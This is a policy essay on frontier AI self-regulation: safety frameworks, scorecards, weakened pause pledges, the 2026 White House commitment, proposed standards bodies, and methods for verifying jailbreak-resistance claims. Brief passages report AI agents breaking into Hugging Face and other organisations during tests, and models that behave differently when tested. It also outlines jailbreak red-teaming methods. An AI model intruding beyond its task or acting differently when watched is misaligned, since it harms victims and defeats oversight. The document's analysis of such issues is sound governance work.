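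The deadline may still have done some good. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks, up from three in the first edition in August 2024. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so this promise is much harder to fudge than one to "invest in cybersecurity".

### What the frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI then has to put strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development.

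In Seoul the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards couldn't keep the risk below thresholds the companies had set themselves. This was their strongest commitment, because keeping it could mean giving up a product after spending heavily on it.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by December 2025, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a policy covering both parts of their Seoul commitment.

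Even those six left themselves discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and that it is often unclear who would decide. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

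Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This comparison uses only what AI companies already do, whereas it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. The gap is widest in governance, for example in who oversees risk decisions and who audits them. Companies can fix this without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

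The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company with a poor document may still behave well. But a vague document makes it hard to show later that the company broke a commitment.

How well a threshold works also depends on what the model is compared with. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which suggests that a dangerous ability might count for less once other tools offer it too. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against their competitors, standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own. Some thresholds avoid this by using a baseline that doesn't change when a rival releases a new model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold on weapons of mass destruction uses a baseline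 without generative AI.

### The latest scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' behaviour as well as their documents. The Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public material and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall result and its results in two of the areas.

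| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Meta improved on the previous edition, from winter 2025, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its release decisions, so a model could cross a threshold without consequences.

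A grade in the index doesn't measure how secure a company's models are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The scores also cover matters such as military contracts and users' privacy, so a company can lose marks for reasons unrelated to security.

The Institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't a neutral observer. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering its own questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could do neither and still run very secure systems. Outsiders can't reproduce the result, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 of their scores with reasons.

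Still, the Institute's views alone don't explain the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the first three places in Wang and colleagues' study, and Anthropic came first in Stelling and colleagues'. But all three scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish. FAR.AI, which attacked the models themselves, found a far wider gap between OpenAI and Google than their identical C grades suggest.

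### Promises that changed

The reviewers' most serious criticism concerns the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to stop voluntarily when a model comes close to a danger threshold. These four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained both kinds of halting condition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

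Anthropic has made the clearest change to its commitments. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

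Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

A reasonable argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful company loses money and influence. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made its promise in 2023. A pledge to pause matters only when a company has much to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose in a close race. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to stop.

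Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because some early thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen. Anthropic at least published its change in a new version, which is better than quietly ignoring the old one. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a record of each change and the reason for it, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

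The companies now offer a joint pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would also support a pause. A company can support such a pause without expecting ever to have to carry it out. Each offer depends on several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The Institute points out that no company has offered to go first. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

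Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually dropped their bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Institute.

### When companies held back

AI companies sometimes give up revenue for the sake of safety. Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, so it gave up a good deal by withholding its best one, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and it could write working attacks, in some cases for less than $50. Anthropic withheld it before anyone was known to have used it in an attack.

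Anthropic also kept a promise by refusing to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost a contract as a result. But the company couldn't see everything its customer did, which made it hard to be sure that the military had respected its limits. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

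OpenAI didn't stop the test after the alarm in June, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It then paused training in August and September 2026 and shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that a leading company will accept delays to deal with a problem it has already had, but weaker evidence that it would stop in time to prevent one, which is what the frameworks promised.

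Some other restrictions were not voluntary. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 under export-control rules, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough to release with its safeguards, so this case is evidence of the government's caution rather than of self-regulation.

Mythos is therefore the best evidence for the companies' side. It shows that a developer can hold back a finished model before a disaster happens, at least when it has a clear reason to fear what the model can do. But Anthropic alone made that decision, and a competitor with a similar model would have been free to release it.

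### Telling outsiders when something goes wrong

The leading companies got some of their best grades in the index for sharing information. But most of the ten indicators in that area cover planned publications, policy positions and participation in voluntary schemes, and only one deals directly with reporting serious incidents and notifying governments.

The White House commitments are even less specific. The companies promised to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, but they didn't promise to tell the victims of an incident or to report incidents by any deadline. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a lasting arrangement to give the US government non-public information. Both had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

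When AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026, the victims had little to rely on. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered learned of it only because Anthropic searched its records. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing what it found.

In both cases the company was slow to tell others mainly because it was slow to understand what had happened. A stronger promise to disclose incidents wouldn't have solved that without better monitoring, but it could help when a company knows about a danger and hesitates to disclose it. The Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

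Employees are often the first to see a problem, as some at OpenAI did in May. If managers don't act on a warning, an employee may have to choose between keeping quiet and going to a regulator or the press, and company policy affects how risky it is to speak out. The Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but concluded that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. It urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

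## When does self-regulation work, and does it suit AI?

Self-regulation can work, but in its best-known success, among the operators of American nuclear plants, a strict government regulator also oversaw the companies, and they hardly competed with one another. AI companies compete fiercely, and nobody has said what would happen to one that broke the promises of September 2026. So they will probably keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop the hard ones, which is roughly what they have done so far.

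### The case for letting companies regulate themselves

Developers usually learn about a model's flaws before anyone outside can use it, and they can change the training data or add a safeguard without waiting for permission. Zhou Hui (周, 2024), in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how AI developers govern their own models, adds that developers are upstream of everyone else. A flaw in a model passes into every product that other companies build on it, so one fix to the model can protect all of their customers.

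Governments would find this hard to match. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) attributes this assessment to people involved in the industry's plans for a body of its own, so it isn't neutral.

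Rules also go out of date. Where the White House commitments of 2023 mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A law with the same threshold would by now cover many cheap and ordinary models, and Congress would have to amend it. Companies can rewrite a voluntary commitment in a week. (They can weaken it just as quickly, as four of them did with their promises to pause.)

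Supporters also argue that voluntary promises can be enforced. The Cato Institute expects that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for deceiving the public about its safety practices. It also argues that if a model causes harm, the record of controls and audits would help a judge tell recklessness from an honest accident. Courts might even come to treat the promise as the standard for any careful developer, including one that never signed. Cato accepts that this would require lawsuits and therefore take time.

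### What six companies promised in September 2026

The White House accord is formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. By Cato's account, each company agrees to do four things:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. Give an internal team the power to see that staff carry out those controls.
3. Hire an external auditor to evaluate whether the company has done the first two things.
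4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the internal team and consider the auditor's reports.

In June 2026, OpenAI let a cybersecurity test continue after an alarm. In a case like this, the parts of the Commitment could support one another. The internal team should have the power to stop the test. If it didn't use that power, the auditor could ask why, and the board committee would have to deal with the answer.

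How much this adds depends on the auditor's job, which sources describe differently. Cato describes an auditor who evaluates whether the company has adopted its controls. In December the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", according to Reuters, which is a much larger task. An auditor with the narrower job would have no grounds to object if a company followed its own procedures perfectly but released a model that an expert could break in a day.

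Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts, with the power to blow the whistle, in their development work. He compares them to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who come from many countries. But AI companies may choose their own auditors. Cato sees this as an advantage because it avoids a government licensing system. It also lets a company avoid an auditor with a reputation for being difficult.

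The companies agreed tight deadlines with the White House on 3 December. By the end of that month, when the auditors are due, each company should also have formed its internal team and announced how it will introduce its controls. The companies will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The minimum internal standards are due the same day, so the first reviews may cover standards that are only days old.

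Even the Commitment's defenders find gaps in it. Cato asks who decides whether controls are "robust", and whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. It also asks whether the penalty for failure would be a fine or something closer to a ban, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic. Because the Commitment doesn't define the government's role, Cato worries that the government could punish companies almost at will, while people who distrust the companies worry that it won't punish them at all.

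### The objections

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, points out that President Biden followed them with an executive order, which President Trump later overrode. Buchanan thinks the advances since then make federal action more necessary. He has also consulted for Anthropic and other AI firms, so he isn't hostile to the industry.

Critics of self-regulation include Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants Congress to act, and Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Wheeler stresses the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Even a board committee that is independent of the managers can look at a risk from the company's point of view.

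Sanger compares AI with other dangerous products. Drug companies can't approve their own drugs, and Boeing can't certify its own planes. AI companies need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the model that will run in it. The comparison is a good argument for having someone outside the company decide whether to release a model, but it is less helpful on how that person would decide. Drug regulators can ask for clinical trials, while AI has no test that experts trust as much.

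### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious form of self-regulation in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that any such body's effectiveness would depend on design choices people were already making.

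OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with its rivals on an AI standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

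The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as it is provisionally called, would turn the companies' promises into specific, testable standards, including ones for reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies were still discussing whether it would test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about becoming chief executive. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a launch.

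The loss of federal oversight matters because FINRA depends on it. US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a brokerage can't escape an unwelcome finding by resigning. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

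An AI company could resign from a purely private body and keep selling its models. The members could make that harder by contract, for example by each paying a large deposit that they would forfeit if they broke the rules. But Stan notes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers, and the tasks reported so far don't include the boldest part of Hassabis's proposal, slowing the industry down.

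Certifying auditors might be the body's most useful task. It would stop a company from hiring an unqualified friend, but the industry would still decide who is qualified to audit it.

### When it pays to keep a promise

A simple formula from the economics of law enforcement helps to explain why these details matter. Suppose a company cares only about money. It keeps a promise if

C < p × (F + R)

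Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that the company is caught if it breaks the promise, F is the penalty, and R is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation. The right-hand side is the company's expected loss from breaking the promise.

This table describes a hypothetical company that has promised to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. All the numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

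| Situation | p | F | R | Expected loss | C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 200 | 300 | 50 | 100 | Break the promise |
| Twice the penalty | 10% | 400 | 300 | 70 | 100 | Break the promise |
| Twice the chance of being caught | 20% | 200 | 300 | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| Both changes | 20% | 400 | 300 | 140 | 100 | Keep the promise |
| Both changes, but a rival ignores the rule | 20% | 400 | 300 | 140 | 200 | Break the promise |

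Doubling the penalty adds $20 million to the expected loss, and doubling the chance of being caught adds $50 million. Doing both adds $90 million, more than the two separate increases combined, because the higher penalty applies in twice as many cases. Even a huge fine has no effect if nobody can detect a breach, and perfect detection has little effect if breaches have no consequences.

In the last row, a competitor releases its model on time and takes $100 million of the careful company's business. Keeping the promise now costs $200 million, so the same penalty is no longer enough. To restore the incentive, the chance of being caught would have to rise from 20% to about 29%. A rule that also stopped the competitor would bring the cost back to $100 million.

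Under pure self-regulation F is zero, so compliance depends on detection and reputation. In this example the company would keep its promise only if its chance of being caught were above one in three. The FTC could add a penalty, but probably a modest one at first, because in a first deception case it usually obtains an order to stop. It can seek fines if the company later breaks that order. The FTC would also need a promise specific enough to be false, so a company that fears such a case can protect itself by promising less or using vaguer terms.

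A pause would cost much more than the table shows. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. If Anthropic spread the fixed part evenly, it would owe about $3.5 billion a month, whether or not it had a new model to sell. The article argues that Anthropic should postpone its public offering because shareholders who expect steady growth would make a pause even harder. That effect seems likely, though a company about to sell shares also has an unusually valuable reputation to protect.

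The article's stronger point concerns limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A chemical company can insure itself against an explosion and compensate the victims, but an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth. The developer can't pay more than it has, so F has a ceiling however severe the law is. This is a reason to require checks before release as well as penalties afterwards.

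Companies aren't as calculating as the formula implies. Some of the people who run them would keep a promise even if it lost the company money, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without any legal duty to. The formula also depends on a company knowing when it is breaking a promise, and in 2026 some companies didn't know what their own agents had done. Heavy penalties might even discourage a company from searching its records, unless the penalty were smaller for breaches it found and reported itself.

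### Two older experiments

The chemical and nuclear industries each turned to self-regulation after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, but at first they did not need outside certification and faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

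In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme were cleaning up faster than companies outside it. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that US law requires from factories, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

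The members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers had also been more likely to join, possibly because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so the programme may not have caused the slower progress, but the results don't support the idea that joining made companies cleaner. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

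In the 2000s the association began requiring independent certification, which made it more likely that someone would notice a member with no working system for managing its risks. But the certifiers examined that system, so a certificate showed that a company had suitable procedures, not how much its plants polluted. The same limit would apply to an AI auditor who checked only whether a company had adopted its controls.

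American nuclear operators regulated themselves much better. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 turned the public against the whole industry, and within the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees studied the institute through interviews and documents for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

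The Institute sent teams, including experienced staff from other operators, to inspect and grade every plant. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the chief executives when they met, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's shared insurer also followed the results. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell sharply over the following years.

Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. The Institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then pressed the owner's board for new leadership, and the top executives left. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the general improvement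 was due to the Institute.

### How AI compares

The two cases suggest several conditions for success. The table compares them with the position of the AI companies that signed the Joint Commitment.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all of them | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No |
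| Outsiders inspect | Yes, in detail | Not required | Promised, with unclear scope |
| Failure has consequences | Yes, with a regulator as last resort | Hardly any | Undefined |
| Everyone takes part | Every operator | Members of one association | Six companies |
| Experts agree on what to measure | Largely | Yes, for pollution | No |

Competition is probably the biggest difference. In the Institute's early decades, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. They could also share their methods freely, because a plant in Illinois didn't take customers from one in Georgia. President Trump said of the AI companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed something close to that, with the main American developers and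 three or four Chinese ones testing each other's models before release. But an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets and could gain from delaying the model, so independent auditors suit AI better.

An accident at one AI company can hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians and reporters questioned the whole industry, and a worse accident might bring strict rules for everyone. That gives the leading companies a selfish reason to want their competitors to be careful. But a smaller failure might send customers to a rival, whereas nuclear operators had little to gain from one another's troubles.

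Companies also choose whether to take part and which pledges to sign. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments. They agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had signed the White House accord but not this one, and that nobody had explained how it would work in practice. Customers who care about shutdowns would have to check which pledges each company had signed.

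Companies can easily sign broadly worded principles. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from six large technology companies present. One principle asks developers and the companies that use their models to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Almost any conduct could count as proportionate, so it would be very hard to catch a company breaking that rule, and p in the formula is close to zero.

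Better measurement would help, but it wasn't enough under Responsible Care. The law required chemical companies to publish their toxic releases, yet members of the programme improved more slowly than other firms. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants common standards of measurement, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the fault. Without these, she warns, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The planned standards body could provide the measurements and perhaps the reporting, but a duty to fix faults would require either its members' consent or a government to impose it.

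### Industry pledges on top of compulsory rules in China

Chinese companies also make voluntary pledges, but within a compulsory system. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, describes this system as a chain of algorithm registration, safety assessment and targeted enforcement campaigns. A company completes an assessment and registers a generative AI service before launching it.

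In December 2024 an industry alliance published a set of AI safety commitments drafted by CAICT, a state institute, and 22 companies had signed by the time of the report. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done on six subjects, including model safety, transparency and research into frontier risks. Because a state institute drafted the commitments, this arrangement is less independent than self-regulation in the United States, and signatories have to consider their relations with the authorities as well as their reputation with customers.

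Disclosure falls far short of verification, and CAICT's count doesn't show whether the practices worked. CAICT also acknowledges that companies have no common place to share information about flaws and attacks, and haven't agreed on how to test a model's safety. It adds that in large companies, AI safety often belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff it depends on. An American company that appoints an "empowered" internal team could easily have the same problem.

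Zhou, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks companies choose which risks to take seriously out of self-interest. They work hard to prevent plainly illegal output and leaks of personal data, since either could bring penalties and drive away users. They have much less reason to look for subtle bias, or for false statements that are hard to check, because the law is unclear, the work is expensive and few customers notice. Outside experts may sit on a company's committees, but they often lack the power to change its decisions.

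The formula predicts this pattern. Compulsory rules raise the expected loss only for the risks they cover, so a company loses little by neglecting the others. Zhou still sees self-governance as a valuable addition to the law, because of what developers know and how fast they can act. But Zhou wants lawmakers to turn the most important ethical principles into legal duties with technical standards, so that companies have less freedom to choose which risks are worth paying to reduce.

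## What must a technical measure look like for outsiders to verify it?

Outsiders can verify a security claim about a large model only if the company makes the claim precise enough to be disproved and lets other people produce or check the evidence. Much of this is possible today, and a first outside audit might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. It is much harder to prove that customers are using the same model the company tested, and testers still have no reliable way to deal with models that behave differently in tests than in normal use.

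A verifiable claim has six requirements:

1. a precise claim with a stated threat model
2. evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's word
3. testing by people who adapt their attacks to the safeguards
4. proof that the tested model is the one in use
5. checks that continue after release
6. protection for trade secrets and dangerous findings

Suppose a company announces, "Our model will not help make biological weapons." This sentence meets none of the six requirements, but the company can turn it into a claim that meets them.

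### Making the claim precise

In a promise such as "Our model will not help anyone make a weapon," the word "help" is too broad. Explaining how vaccines work gives a little help to someone who wants to make a weapon, so a company that kept the promise literally would have to refuse to discuss biology at all. "Our model" could mean the public chatbot, a version built for one customer, or the same weights without safeguards. "Will not" covers both a student's casual attempt and a year of work by a state laboratory. If someone gets a dangerous answer, the company can say that it never meant to promise so much.

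The company therefore has to choose an attacker and define success. In this example, the attacker has a biology degree, an ordinary paid account, $10,000 and 100 hours. He succeeds if the model answers at least five of ten secret questions about biological weapons, with at least half the detail it gives when its safeguards are off. The company then claims that fewer than one in 20 such attackers would succeed.

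I have made these numbers up, but an outsider could now prove the company wrong. The claim also clearly excludes some threats, such as dishonest employees, stolen weights and state weapons programmes. A precise claim can still be weak, since a company could promise to resist an attacker who gives up after ten minutes. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the threat model is realistic before they look at the evidence.

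Agreeing on definitions can take years. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law repeatedly uses the term "severe risk" without defining it. She compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

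The company might begin with 3,000 automated jailbreak attempts, all of which fail. This doesn't show that the safeguards never fail. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

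The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that its safeguards fail less than 0.1% of the time (3/3,000). If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials in a row would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

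| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A single success in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. A determined attacker breaks both assumptions. He learns from each refusal, so his later attempts are better. Once he finds a prompt that works, he can reuse it, and it may be almost certain to work again. He can also try a kind of attack that the company never thought of.

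The company's own trials may not be independent either. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of ten attacks, each reworded 300 times, and that all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together. The company then has only ten independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n rule is only a rough guide for numbers this small.)

### Counting attackers

A better test counts attackers rather than attempts. Each expert gets the full 100 hours to study how the safeguards respond and can change tactics as often as they like. If 59 experts try and all fail, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such experts would succeed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The test would take 5,900 hours, somewhat more than the roughly 4,700 hours people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers. At an assumed $150 an hour, the experts' pay would total $885,000.

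The experts have to be at least as capable as the attackers described in the claim, and they have to work separately. If the fortieth expert breaks in and the company fixes the flaw, the count of failed attacks goes back to zero, because the first 39 experts attacked a different system. Otherwise a company could keep patching and testing until a series of experts happened to fail.

Even if the claim is true, almost 50 of 1,000 attackers could succeed, and the first of them could post the method online. More generally, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a limited number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Outside testers can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but if they find none, that only makes it more likely that there are none.

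### What testers need to see

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets testers retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives testers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as training data and internal test results.

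Testers need more than black-box access to check the biological claim. The claim depends on how much detail the model gives without safeguards, so testers need a version without them. They should also be able to test each classifier separately, since someone who sees only a refusal can't tell which layer produced it. Retraining can reveal dangerous knowledge that the model has but normally withholds, which matters if anyone steals the weights.

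Deeper access is useful even when real attackers won't have it. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, where they could see everything, and then trying them on closed ones. A tester who can only send prompts might never find such an attack.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate and treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system would behave in practice.

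The biological claim is about what a customer can get out of the model, so testers should judge it with black-box tests. Deeper access gives them a better chance of finding attacks that would disprove it. They also have to keep their questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

### Not taking the company's word

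In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published figures showing its own models' progress on this metric. The figures may well be right, but they came from the company's internal code, so outsiders couldn't verify them or use them to hold the company to a limit.

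An external audit is the usual remedy. The table compares the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Practices that differ from the documents; hidden models |
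| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

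In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that companies had already tried first-level audits. They expected the second level to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027. The 59-expert test alone would cost more than a typical first-level audit, so the biological claim needs something like the second level. A leading developer should be able to afford that, since training a frontier model costs many times more.

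Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could pass an audit by withholding damaging evidence.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

An auditor may find the public chatbot safe without knowing that the company built a version with fewer safeguards for one large customer. The company might also replace the tested model a week later. Auditors can check for a replacement by comparing the public service's answers with those of the model they tested, since each model's answers have distinctive statistical patterns. This method is practical but gives only statistical evidence.

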